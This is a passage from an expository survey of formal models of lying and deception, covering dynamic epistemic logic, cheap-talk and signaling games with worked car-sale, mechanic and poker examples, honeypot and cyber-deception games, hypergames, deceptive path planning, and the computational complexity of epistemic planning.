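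The buyer's reasoning depends on her being aware of what she does and doesn't believe. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that if a model places no conditions on belief, the only true lies are statements that are never false. For a single agent with consistent and introspective beliefs, they give a test that identifies true lies from their form, as long as the hearer considers the statement possible. At the time, nobody had found such a test for several agents.

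Other statements become true only in some situations. "The car is safe, and you believe it is" starts out false if the buyer is undecided. Announcing it makes it true if the car is safe, but not otherwise.

Announcing a statement repeatedly can keep changing whether it is true. Ågotnes and colleagues showed that for any sequence of "true" and "false", there is a statement and a situation in which repeated announcement produces exactly that sequence. They also conjectured which sequences a statement can be guaranteed to follow whenever it starts with the sequence's first truth value. Yamada (2026) disproved the conjecture and proved a corrected classification in *Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements*.

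A statement made true by a lie can become false when it is announced again. If a statement always remains true after one truthful announcement, it remains true after any number of them. But for every number k, there is a true lie that is certain to be true after each of the first k announcements and can become false after the next one. Yamada traces this difference to the fact that announcements only remove possibilities. The statement about the car, once it has become true, stays true however often it is repeated.

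In all these cases the facts stay fixed and only beliefs change. A lie can also come true because people act on it. Ågotnes and colleagues adapt a Chinese folktale in which Mei wants two friends, Yingtai and Shanbo, to come to her party. Each will come only if the other does, and neither plans to. Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming. Both change their minds and come, so both lies come true. To model this, they add private announcements and updates that change facts. The update itself includes the rule that each friend comes if he or she expects the other, whereas a game theorist would derive that rule from how much each friend wants to see the other.

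All of these models also start with a fixed list of agents, so they cannot represent a lie that invents someone, such as a car seller's false claim that another buyer is coming at noon. *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) removes that restriction. Its main example is the children's book *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse scares off a fox by inventing a monster that eats foxes. In the updated model, the fox believes in the gruffalo and attributes beliefs to it, while the mouse does not believe it exists. The same method could model the seller's invented buyer, including her supposed belief that the car is a bargain.

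### What the logic leaves out on purpose

Van Ditmarsch uses the traditional definition of a lie but drops the intention to deceive, so a seller who jokes that his car won Le Mans counts as a liar.

Van Ditmarsch defends this by comparing his logic to the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after its three founders. AGM describes how an agent should fit new information into her existing beliefs but does not cover how she came to accept that information. The comparison works well for the hearer, whose arrows change in the same way whatever the speaker intended. It is less convincing for the speaker, because deception, as defined earlier, requires an intention, and the updated model shows only that the buyer has a false belief that the seller does not share.

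The logic also does not explicitly represent who did what. As van Ditmarsch acknowledges, it cannot distinguish a seller lying to a buyer from an event that neither of them caused but that they observe differently. To make that distinction, it would need the operator E from the previous section or the "sees to it" operator used by Bonnet and colleagues.

The logics also lack probability. A hearer believes a lie either completely or not at all, and she cannot become more confident when a second person repeats it, so modeling graded trust requires other tools. She can catch a lie, but she does not treat the liar differently the next time. Van Ditmarsch lists these as limitations and leaves open how much computation the logics require.

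Finally, the logic gives the seller no reason to lie.

Van Ditmarsch overdraws the contrast between his approach and economics. He describes economists' work on "cheap talk" as about false promises, in which someone announces a plan without intending to carry it out, while he is interested in statements and what they lead people to believe. But in the sender-receiver games that Sobel analyses, the message can also be about the state of the world, as the seller's is.

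His other contrast is more accurate. Economists assign probabilities to lying and telling the truth and test those probabilities in experiments, while he distinguishes only between lies that hearers always believe and lies that they never believe because they already believe the opposite. He does see a use for payoffs in "lying games", one of his suggestions for further research, in which players can make true or false announcements, try to bring about particular states of knowledge, and incur a heavy penalty if caught lying.

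## Lying and deception in games of communication

Van Ditmarsch's proposed lying games would add payoffs to a logic, whereas economists start from the payoffs and ask what an informed person will say. In the car sale, the buyer ignores what the seller says because the seller wants a sale whatever the car is like. Talk becomes informative when the two parties' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of that case.

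### Cheap talk, solved for one case

Suppose the buyer now owns the car and takes it to a mechanic. The state θ is the amount of repair work the car needs, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete overhaul), and every value is equally likely. The mechanic inspects the car and tells the buyer something about θ. The buyer then orders an amount of work, a.

Her payoff is −(a − θ)², so she wants exactly the work the car needs. His payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b now stands for his bias rather than the buyer. Here b = 0.1, so he wants slightly more work than the car needs. Economists call his messages cheap talk because sending them does not itself lower his payoff and she cannot check them.

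The receiver cannot learn θ exactly in any equilibrium. If she took the sender's figures at face value, he would add 0.1 to each. If she subtracted 0.1 to compensate, he would add 0.2, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

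To find an equilibrium with two intervals, let c be the cut between "little work" and "a lot of work":

1. If she hears "little work", she knows that θ is between 0 and c, and her best order is the midpoint, c/2. If she hears "a lot of work", it is (c + 1)/2.
2. A mechanic who finds θ = c must be indifferent between the two messages. If he preferred one of them, so would mechanics just across the cut, and they would switch.
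3. His ideal order, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two orders: c + 0.1 = ½[c/2 + (c + 1)/2]. This gives c = 0.3.
4. Her orders are then 0.15 and 0.65. At the cut he would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each, so he gets −0.0625 either way.

Mechanics who find less than 0.3 prefer the 0.15 order to the 0.65 order, and those who find more prefer the 0.65 order. Nobody gains by deviating. The intervals are unequal because the mechanic has a motive to exaggerate. A report of little work goes against that motive, so it can be fairly precise and cover only findings below 0.3, while "a lot of work" covers 0.3 to 1.

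A finer division is impossible. For any cut between neighbouring intervals of lengths L and L′, her orders lie L/2 below the cut and L′/2 above it. Their midpoint has to be 0.1 above the cut, so L′ = L + 0.4. Three intervals would therefore have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if L is zero.

The mechanic cannot do better with a scheme that doesn't use intervals either, because for any two orders she might place, mechanics below a certain θ prefer the smaller one and those above it prefer the larger. Jiang's (2024) lecture slides, *Cheap Talk and Bayesian Persuasion Models*, give the general result that equilibrium actions lie some minimum distance apart. With these payoffs, that distance is 0.2. Jiang connects this coarseness to companies that disclose a range instead of a figure and to dividends that rarely change.

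A second equilibrium, called babbling, always exists, in which the receiver ignores the sender and orders 0.5. Her average loss is then 0.083, compared with 0.031 in the two-interval equilibrium. Sobel points out that the ability to lie hurts both players here. If the sender could commit to telling the whole truth, the receiver's loss would be zero and his own would fall from 0.041 to 0.01.

### The same outcome with honest or dishonest words

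The mechanic has told no lies so far, provided that "a lot of work" means 0.3 or more. Sobel defines lying by the accepted meanings of words. For every set of states Θ₀, the language contains a message that means "the state is in Θ₀", and a sender lies by sending it when the true state θ is not in Θ₀. The message is true if θ is in the set, but it is the whole truth only if θ is the set's only member.

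Players in the game need not use words in their accepted sense. Suppose the mechanic says "0.3 or more" whenever the car needs less than 0.3, and "less than 0.3" whenever it needs more. The buyer knows this and orders 0.15 when she hears "0.3 or more". Every statement the mechanic makes is now a lie, but every car gets the same work as before.

Sobel's relabelling lemma generalises the example. Let π be any permutation of the messages. If the sender says π(m) whenever he would have said m in the original equilibrium, and the receiver responds to π(m) as she used to respond to m, the new strategies are also an equilibrium. The sender has no reason to prefer one set of words to another, because messages affect payoffs only through the receiver's response.

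Any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game in which the receiver's response varies therefore has a dishonest version. In Crawford and Sobel's game, every equilibrium also has an honest version. An observer who recorded only how much work each car needed and how much it got could not tell whether the mechanic was lying, because she would also need to know what the mechanic's words meant. In logical models, the formula C_sb p ∧ B_s ¬p fixes the meaning of the speaker's words from the start.

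Economists can narrow down which messages senders use by adding assumptions. Sobel describes work with Kartik in which senders with more serious cases must send weakly higher messages, and receivers must respond to higher messages with weakly higher actions. Eliminating strategies that a player never has reason to use then leaves only the highest messages in use, so senders exaggerate systematically without fooling anyone.

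### How a hearer who makes no mistakes can be deceived

In equilibrium the receiver knows the sender's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. When the buyer hears "0.3 or more" from the honest mechanic, she expects 0.65, which is correct on average. It seems nobody could deceive her.

Sobel's answer lies in his comparison with the other available messages, which he makes one state at a time. Let m be the message sent and n another message that the sender could have sent. Let μ(·|m) be the receiver's probabilities for the states after m, y(m) her decision, and U_S and U_R the two payoffs. In state θ:

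- **Deception:** m is deceptive if μ(·|m) = λμ(·|n) + (1 − λ)ρ, for some n that leaves θ possible, some λ from 0 up to but not including 1, and some distribution ρ with ρ(θ) = 0. Her belief after m is then a blend of her belief after n and a belief that rules out the truth.
- **Damage:** m is damaging if U_R(θ, y(m)) < U_R(θ, y(n)) for some n, so that another message would have led her to a better decision.
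- **Bluff:** m is a bluff if it is deceptive and U_S(θ, m, y_R(θ, m)) < U_S(θ, n, y_R(θ, n)) for some n, where y_R is what she would do if she knew θ. He would have acted differently towards someone who knew the truth.

Under this definition, a receiver cannot be deceived if she ignores the sender, since all messages leave her with the same belief. She also cannot be deceived if she learns the state exactly. With finitely many messages, the sender always has at least one that is not deceptive.

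Suppose the mechanic finds that the car needs 0.35 and truthfully says "0.3 or more". She orders 0.65, 0.3 too much. If he had said "less than 0.3", she would have ordered 0.15, only 0.2 too little. His message is therefore damaging, as it is for every state between 0.3 and 0.4, or one car in ten. But it isn't deceptive, because the only other message in use would have led her to rule out the true state.

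This verdict depends on Sobel's formula treating all wrong states alike, a choice he acknowledges. Under the formula, believing that the car needs 0.29 when it needs 0.35 is no more accurate than believing it needs nothing. He suggests that where states have a natural order, beliefs closer to the truth could count as more accurate. By that standard, the mechanic might well be deceiving her.

Whether a mechanic is deceiving the buyer under Sobel's definition can also depend on messages that nobody sends. Suppose the buyer would interpret "hardly anything" to mean less than 0.1, and would order 0.05. No mechanic would gain by saying it, so the two-interval equilibrium survives. But a mechanic who finds 0.06 and says "less than 0.3" is deceiving her, because he could have brought her closer to the truth by saying "hardly anything". If she would have interpreted "hardly anything" as another way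 of saying "less than 0.3", he would not be deceiving her, even though both of them behave the same way in either case.

The mechanic never bluffs. If she knew θ, she would ignore whatever he said, so he would gain nothing by choosing one message over another. Bluffing requires messages or actions that have consequences of their own.

### A bluff in numbers

Poker is Sobel's main example of bluffing. Cheap talk would not work between poker players because their interests are directly opposed. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, every equilibrium of a zero-sum cheap-talk game gives both players the payoffs they would get from babbling. Poker players therefore have to back what they convey with bets.

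In a small version of poker, two players each put one coin in the pot. One player draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and looks at it. He can fold and lose his coin, or bet a second one. If he bets, the other player can fold and lose her coin, or call by adding a second coin. After a call, he wins the pot if the card is high, and she wins it if the card is low.

With a high card he always bets. If he never bet with a low card, she would fold to every bet, and he would do better to start bluffing. If he always bet, she would always call, and he would do better to stop. In equilibrium he bets with one low card in three and she calls two bets in three. Both are then indifferent:

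- After a bet, the probability of a high card is ½ ÷ (½ + ⅙) = ¾. Calling costs her ¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 coin on average, the same as folding.
- With a low card, betting gives him ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 2 = −1, again the same as folding.

When he bets with a low card, she thinks a high card three times as likely as a low one. If he had folded, she would have been certain that the card was low. Her belief after the bet is thus one quarter of the belief she would have had after a fold and three quarters of a belief that excludes the truth, so the bet is deceptive with λ = ¼. It is also a bluff, since she would have called if she had known the card, and he would have lost two coins instead of one. It isn't a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning. (A bet also changes her stakes directly, unlike a message in Sobel's basic model.)

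He bluffs in one hand in six and gains a third of a coin per hand on average. The gain comes from his high cards, since his bluffs lose as much on average as folding would. She has to call some bets to limit his bluffing, so a high card earns him 5/3 coins on average instead of the one coin it would earn if she always folded.

A logician can define a bluff and work out what the other player believes after it, but cannot derive that the bettor will bluff with a third of his low cards or that his profit comes from his high cards. The game-theoretic model also predicts how play changes with the rules. If the bettor has to bet two coins instead of one, he bluffs with half his low cards and the other player calls only half his bets.

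### Whether this is deception

A philosopher could object that the bluffer gives his opponent no false belief. She thinks the card has a three-in-four chance of being high, and three in four players who bet do have a high card, so she has been unlucky but has made no mistake. The economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, accept this reasoning and hold that false beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis".

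Sobel replies that the philosophers' condition is too broad for games. He counts as false any belief that gives the true state a probability below one, and some senders cannot credibly make the receiver certain of the truth. But philosophers usually mean something narrower by a false belief. Someone who gives rain a 30 per cent chance does not falsely believe that it will stay dry, even if it rains. Sobel's reply therefore does not answer the objection, and his "deception" is better understood as misleading someone relative to what one could have conveyed.

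A threshold for belief would bring the two notions closer. If a probability above 70 per cent counts as belief, the opponent falsely believes that the card is high, and the bluffer does not share her belief. Given that he intended this, he has deceived her in the ordinary sense. If the threshold is 80 per cent, she does not hold that belief, so the same bluff does not deceive her. The equilibrium determines her probability but provides no basis for choosing either threshold.

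Another possible standard is the receiver's prior belief, so that a message deceives if it leaves her further from the truth than she was before. Sobel rejects this partly because it could class a message as deceptive even if she ignores every message. The two standards differ on partial disclosure. A car dealer who shows a buyer one reassuring page of an inspection report may leave her better informed. If so, he hasn't deceived her by the prior standard, but he has by Sobel's if he could have shown her the whole report.

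### When lies cost something

In practice, a sender's choice of words usually affects his payoff directly. A mechanic who exaggerates may have to fake a worn part, may face a fine if an inspector checks his work, or may simply dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008), the penalty for lying grows as the sender's claim gets further from the truth. A chance that the receiver takes claims literally affects the sender in a similar way. The relabelling lemma no longer holds, since changing the words now changes the payoffs.

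Suppose the mechanic reports that the work needed is r when the true amount is θ, and misstating it lowers his payoff by k(r − θ)². With b = 0.1 and k = 1, a mechanic who finds 0.5 reports about 0.6. The buyer knows that he exaggerates, so she subtracts 0.1 and orders 0.5. If he told the truth, she would still assume he was exaggerating and order only 0.4. If he reported more than 0.6, the extra penalty for lying would exceed his gain from a larger order.

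In the first section's example, everybody knew that sellers added two points to a car's score. Kartik derives such a convention from the payoffs instead of assuming it. Over most of the range the exaggeration is close to b/k, so doubling the cost of lying roughly halves it. The exaggeration falls to zero for a car that needs no work.

The exaggeration cannot continue in this way up to θ = 1, because mechanics cannot claim more than 1. Kartik's formulas put the cutoff at about 0.86 in this case. Below it, mechanics claim a different figure for each value of θ, so the buyer can work out θ exactly. Mechanics who find more than that all claim 1, and she orders 0.93. She therefore learns θ exactly for about 86 cars in 100, even though nearly every mechanic lies to her.

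Her average loss falls from 0.031 under cheap talk to about 0.0002. The mechanic's average loss also falls, from 0.041 to about 0.019, including his penalty for lying, because she can now act on what he tells her. These figures are for the type of equilibrium Kartik concentrates on, in which the mechanic's claims reveal the severity of less serious cases, but he makes the same top claim for all the most serious ones. Standard rules for discarding implausible equilibria have limited power in this model, so Kartik defends the choice with monotonic D1, a modified rule that Bernheim and Severinov had proposed. He also cites experiments in which people reveal more than cheap-talk models predict, as one would expect if lying carries a penalty.

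Researchers in computer security have adopted the same structure. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who feeds false coordinates to a drone. Zhang and Zhu call the drone undeceivable where each position leads to a different report, because it can then infer its true position from the false one. They call it deceivable where many positions lead to the same report. This is a weaker notion than causing a false belief. The buyer with the honest two-interval mechanic would count as deceivable for every θ, since she only ever learns an interval.

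### When the receiver has evidence

In Kartik's model, lying lowers the sender's payoff, but nothing exposes the lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes exposes the deceiver. The detector could be software or the liar's own tendency to give himself away. It raises an alarm with probability β if the message is false and with probability α ≤ β if it is true. If α and β are equal, the alarm is uninformative and the game reduces to cheap talk, while a perfect detector would make lying pointless.

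In their application, the usual roles are reversed and the deceiver is the defender of a computer network. Some machines on the network are honeypots, decoys used to attract and study intruders. Real machines are normally busy and honeypots idle, but the defender can run programs that make either look like the other. The attacker sees how busy a machine looks, may notice signs of a disguise, and decides whether to attack. He wants to attack real machines and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the opposite.

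Suppose that half the machines are honeypots and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the attacker. His detector catches 90 per cent of disguises and raises a false alarm for 30 per cent of undisguised machines. In equilibrium, he trusts appearances when there is no alarm, and after an alarm he is indifferent between trusting them and not. This requires disguised and undisguised machines to set off equal numbers of alarms. Since a disguised machine is three times as likely to set one off, there must be three undisguised machines for every disguised one, which means the defender is honest 75 per cent of the time.

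If the attacker's detector instead catches 70 per cent of disguises and raises false alarms for 10 per cent of undisguised machines, the gap between the two rates is still 60 points, but the defender is honest only 25 per cent of the time. The attacker is undecided when the detector raises no alarm. That result is three times as likely for an undisguised machine, so there must be three disguised machines for each undisguised one. Pawlick and colleagues prove more generally that, when stakes are equal and the equilibrium is unique, senders are honest at least half the time if the detector leans towards raising alarms and at most half the time if it leans towards raising none.

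The extra honesty does not help the attacker, who identifies 75 per cent of machines correctly with either detector. He would do better with one that catches 80 per cent of disguises and has a 20 per cent false-alarm rate. If he trusted appearances when it was silent and assumed the opposite when it raised an alarm, he would be right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the defender did. In simulations by Pawlick and colleagues, receivers also did better with such balanced detectors. A regulator choosing a detector would therefore have to decide whether to aim for more truthful messages or better decisions.

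The deceiver can benefit when the other side's detector improves. Pawlick and colleagues find this in a version where an attack on a real machine hurts the defender much more than an attacker's retreat from a honeypot. When only 10 per cent of machines are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything. An attacker with a good detector pays attention to its alarms and sometimes leaves a real machine alone. When 40 per cent are honeypots, the defender does best when the attacker's detector is at its worst. They conclude that a defender should not always try to hide every trace of a disguise, because the traces can deter attacks.

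## Knowledge in game models and what leaving it out saves

The attacker in the honeypot game judges each machine by how busy it looks and revises that judgment if his detector raises an alarm. This is evidence against Sarkadi's charge that payoff models don't represent how agents' knowledge changes. Game theorists have explicitly modeled what players know for decades, and the best-known models come from the economists Robert Aumann and John Harsanyi.

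### Partitions and types

Aumann represented a player's knowledge as a partition of the possible states into cells. The player can tell apart states in different cells but not states in the same cell. In the car sale, the seller's partition has one cell for "safe" and one for "unsafe", while the buyer's has a single cell containing both. An event is a set of states, and a player knows an event if it includes every state in the player's cell that contains the actual state.

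A logician can draw the same partition as a possible-worlds model, with arrows from each state to every state in its cell. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) uses this kind of model and also assigns strategies to each world, so the model can represent whether a player knows what the others will do.

However, a partition cannot represent a deceived buyer. The actual state is always in her current cell, so anything she knows is true. Harsanyi's types can represent mistakes because they use probabilities. A player's type is her private information, including what she believes about the other players. *From Type Spaces to Probability Frames and Back, via Language* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2017) defines a type space as a set of states that describe basic facts, a set of types for each player, and a function that gives each type a probability distribution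 over the states and everyone's types. Players are certain of their own beliefs.

Suppose the buyer asks her cousin about the car before she meets the seller. Half of such cars are safe, and the cousin is right three times in four about either kind. The seller knows whether the car is safe and knows that she asked, but not what she heard. Each player then has two types:

| Type | Beliefs about the car | Beliefs about the other player |
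|---|---|---|
| Seller with a safe car | Certainly safe | ¾ that she heard good news |
| Seller with an unsafe car | Certainly unsafe | ¼ that she heard good news |
| Buyer who heard good news | ¾ that it is safe | ¾ that he knows it is safe |
| Buyer who heard bad news | ¼ that it is safe | ¼ that he knows it is safe |

With the payoffs from the first section, the buyer will buy the car if she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be safe. A buyer who heard good news would therefore buy before the seller said anything, and a seller with an unsafe car thinks there is a one-in-four chance that he faces such a buyer. Bjorndahl and Halpern write B_i^θ φ for "agent i believes that the probability of φ is at least θ". The seller's belief about the buyer's belief is then B_s^¼ B_b^¾ p, a nested formula of the kind used in logic, with probabilities added.

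Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that a type space converts directly into a possible-worlds model with probabilities. Each world combines a state with a type for every player, and in that world each player has the beliefs of their type. The sale becomes a model with four worlds that at least one player considers possible. The conversion leaves the truth of every formula in their language unchanged.

Converting in the other direction is harder, because a possible-worlds model with probabilities doesn't separate the basic facts of a world from the players' beliefs. Bjorndahl and Halpern solve this by choosing a language. The basic statements true in a world determine its state, and the formulas about a player's beliefs determine that player's type. They also show that the universal type space, which in effect contains all others, is essentially the same as the canonical model that logicians build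 from sets of formulas.

Type spaces describe beliefs at one moment, and Bayes' rule updates them when a message arrives. The hearer discards the possibilities that the message rules out, much as in the arrow removal that models a lie, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Bayes' rule is undefined when the hearer gave the message probability zero. Arrow removal fails similarly when a credulous hearer was sure of the opposite, because no arrows remain.

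Some payoff models therefore do represent changing knowledge. *Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016) surveys payoff models of deception and sorts most of them into deception games, Bayesian games (which use types) and hypergames. In all three, at least one player lacks information about the game or about what other players have done.

Game modellers and logicians both set the initial beliefs by hand, the logicians by deciding where the arrows go before anyone speaks. Sarkadi could reply that the game still merely assumes those beliefs, but the same objection would apply to the logical models.

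### What game theorists usually assume and omit

Game theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that all players would have the same beliefs if they had the same information. In the sale with the cousin, the prior gives probability ⅜ each to a safe car with good news and an unsafe car with bad news, and ⅛ each to a safe car with bad news and an unsafe car with good news. All the beliefs in the table follow from these four probabilities.

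A common prior limits how badly anyone can be fooled. Three in four of the buyers who think their car is ¾ likely to be safe will get a safe one. A seller also can't expect to make a buyer certain of a falsehood. If some type of buyer were certain that the car was safe, the prior would have to give probability zero to her being offered an unsafe one, so a seller who knew his car was unsafe would be sure he was not dealing with her.

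Bjorndahl and Halpern's definition does not require a common prior, so a modeller can add a buyer who is certain that every seller is honest. This freedom weakens the model's predictions, because a modeller who can give each player any beliefs can account for almost any purchase.

The other standard assumption is that everybody knows the game. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes epistemic game theory as the study of rational players who know the structure of the game and their opponents' preferences. Davis recounts Aumann and Maschler's objection that people in real conflicts usually know only some of the available strategies and may be unable to work out the payoffs. *Knowing the Model* (2016) raises a similar objection in logic, arguing that an analysis should not start by imposing a commonly known Kripke model on the agents.

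Game models leave out the content of sentences. A logician writes the seller's half-truth, "I drove my children to school in it this morning," as d and gives the buyer the belief d ⊃ p, so the formulas show why the remark misleads her. A game theorist treats the remark as a label and specifies how likely each kind of seller is to use it. These probabilities can produce the same change in the buyer's belief, but they do not show that she inferred one statement from another. If the seller says something the modeller did not list, the model does not specify how she should interpret it.

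### When players see different games

Hypergames drop the assumption that every player knows the game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as a set of players together with the game that each of them perceives. These perceived games can differ in who is playing, what each player can do and which outcomes each prefers. In one of their examples, a player of rock-paper-scissors does not realise that scissors is an option.

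Suppose the seller in the car sale can wind back the odometer, and the buyer doesn't know this is possible. In a first-level hypergame, neither player realises that the other sees a different game, so the seller would expect the buyer to suspect the reading and might not bother to change it. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player is aware of the difference. Here the seller is aware of it, so he also considers the game he thinks the buyer sees, in which she has no reason to doubt a low reading. He needs this second level to plan the deception. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level because people seldom reason further.

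The usual solution concept for hypergames, the hypergame Nash equilibrium, does not predict the outcome of this trick. It is a combination of strategies that is an equilibrium in every player's perceived game. "He winds back the odometer and she buys" cannot qualify, because her game does not include winding back the odometer. Hypergame theorists call the unexpected outcome of such a mismatch a strategic surprise.

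Davis gives an idea of how much a deceiver might have to distort. In a simulated air combat game, each side has seven strategies, so there are 49 possible outcomes and 98 payoffs. Davis searched for false versions of the game that best balanced benefit, cost and risk to the deceiver. The search found seven, and each changed at least 94 of the 98 payoffs. Many carried no risk, either because the victim could do nothing after discovering the deception or because he would discover it only by choosing a strategy that looked worse to him.

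Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that practical applications often simplify or flatten the nested views in hypergame theory. They also found no formal language for describing hypergames to software agents, and they suggest borrowing ideas from epistemic logic.

### Victims who never become suspicious

Some of the models Sarkadi had in mind do fit his complaint. One group deals with deceptive path planning, in which an agent tries to hide where it is going. Suppose the seller is driving to one of two car auctions, each 10 km from his yard, and a rival dealer wants to know which one. He has driven 6 km and is now 6 km from his real destination and 5 km from the other auction.

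If the driver is going to the real destination, his trip will be 12 km long, which is 2 km more than necessary. If he is going to the other auction, he will waste only 1 km. The rival assumes that drivers avoid detours, so he thinks the other auction is more likely. A common formula makes each destination's probability proportional to e^(−w), where w is the wasted distance in kilometres. With this formula, the rival gives the other auction a probability of about 73 per cent.

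*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory of deceptive routes that Masters and Sardina built on observers like this one. A step on the route is deceptive if it leaves the true destination looking no more likely than at least one other. Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the observer can pick out the true destination. Within a certain radius of the destination, deception is no longer worthwhile and the driver should go straight there.

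Masters and Sardina's *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* showed that the probabilities depend only on the seller's starting point and current location, not on the route the rival has watched him take. A rival who has seen the seller double back twice before reaching a junction therefore draws the same conclusion as one who knows where he started and has just spotted him there.

The model represents the rival's changing beliefs about the destination but leaves out his beliefs about the driver. He cannot consider whether the driver took the detour to mislead him, and being fooled once does not change how he reasons the next time. Sarkadi's description is accurate for this part of the rival's mind, which the modeller has replaced with a fixed formula.

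Researchers know about this limitation. Liu and colleagues point out that an observer may be naive, fully aware of the deception or somewhere in between, and that a plan optimised against one model of the observer is optimal only if that model is right. They designed two methods that don't use an explicit model of the observer and tested them on 69 people who were not naive. The participants identified the agent's true goal less reliably than they did with an honest agent. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) notes that earlier work on hiding goals assumed a passive observer, and extends deceptive planning to an adversarial setting.

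*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) lets the modeller vary the victim's awareness. In its Cyber Deception Game, an attacker scans a network to learn what machines are on it, and the defender chooses what the scan will show. A "powerful" attacker knows the defender's exact deception strategy, and a "naive" attacker does not. A later version, *Game Theoretic Cyber Deception to Foil Adversarial Network Reconnaissance*, gives the naive attacker fixed preferences over the machines he observes.

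Suppose a network has four machines, and the defender loses 8 if an attack on the database succeeds but nothing if any other machine is attacked. A naive attacker always goes for whatever looks like a database, so the defender can avoid any loss by making the database and a printer look like each other. A powerful attacker would see through this swap. Against him, the defender does better to make all four machines look alike. The attacker then has to guess, and the defender loses 2 on average.

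### What the logics cost to compute

The remaining premise is that leaving out knowledge makes payoff models tractable. Computer scientists measure tractability by how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the input size n. They generally regard polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as manageable.

The basic task for a logic is model checking, which means determining whether a formula is true in a given model. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, report that this takes polynomial time for formulas about beliefs, however deeply nested, and for the logic of truthful public announcements. The public lies described earlier should be no harder to check, since each one only removes arrows, so the model never grows.

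Private events require more computation. If the seller whispers to the cousin and the buyer does not know which of two things the seller said, the updated model may need two copies of every world, one for each possibility. After ten such whispers it may need 1,024 copies. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that model checking with events of this general kind is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a computer can do it with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps very slowly, and that it is as hard as any problem solvable within that limit. Their algorithm saves memory by examining one possible history at a time instead of building the whole updated model.

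They also proved that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in any model, is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A logician would face the satisfiability problem when checking whether a complicated description of a deception is consistent.

De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that model checking remains PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even with only two agents and three basic facts. The events can be as simple as one person looking at a tossed coin while another sees her look but cannot see the coin. With a single agent, no changes to the facts and no doubt about which world and event are actual, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

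A deceiver needs more than model checking, because he has to find something to say or do. Logicians call this search epistemic planning. The task is to determine whether some sequence of actions from a given list leads from an initial model to a goal, such as "the buyer believes the car is safe and her cousin does not know she believes it". In general the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case correctly.

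*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled an open case by proving that the problem is undecidable even if no action changes any facts and no action's precondition nests one belief inside another. A lie meets both conditions, since it changes no facts about the car and its precondition is B_s ¬p.

Achilleos's proof uses a puzzle about dominoes, known as Post's correspondence problem. Each domino has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The player may use each domino as often as needed and must lay out a row in which the top and bottom spell the same string. No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether this is possible. The proof turns the puzzle into a planning problem in two stages:

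1. Some actions each add a domino to the row. They do this by lengthening two chains of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom.
2. Other actions remove the last symbol from both chains if the symbols match. The plan reaches its goal only if it can remove both chains completely.

An algorithm that could always tell whether a plan exists would therefore also solve the domino puzzle, which is impossible.

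The proof uses specially designed actions that do not resemble anything a car seller would say. If the seller can only make public statements to credulous hearers, his planning problem is decidable. His statements can only remove arrows, and a finite model has finitely many, so a computer can explore every position he could reach.

Planning is decidable in other cases too. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), it is PSPACE-complete if preconditions mention only facts and actions do not change facts. For certain kinds of action, such as public and private announcements, it drops to NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. But banning preconditions about belief rules out B_s ¬p, so the planner could no longer require that a statement be a lie.

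*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) keeps preconditions about knowledge and instead restricts what agents know about each other's knowledge. Its commutativity axiom states that if agent i knows that agent j knows something, then j knows that i knows it. The axiom makes planning decidable by limiting how large the models can get.

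They recommend the axiom for cooperative agents who act in the open, but it suits deceivers badly. The crime boss in the earlier example knows that his man is an FBI agent and that the man knows this himself, but the man does not know that the boss knows. The axiom rules this out. A weaker version allows it and keeps planning decidable for two agents, though not for three or more. Both versions belong to a logic of knowledge, in which whatever an agent knows is true, so no agent in these models can hold the false belief that deception requires.

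### What the games cost to compute

The car sale and the mechanic's cheap talk are simple enough to solve by hand, but games in general are not. If two players' interests are directly opposed, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. For two players with arbitrary payoffs, the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no one knows a fast general method for finding it.

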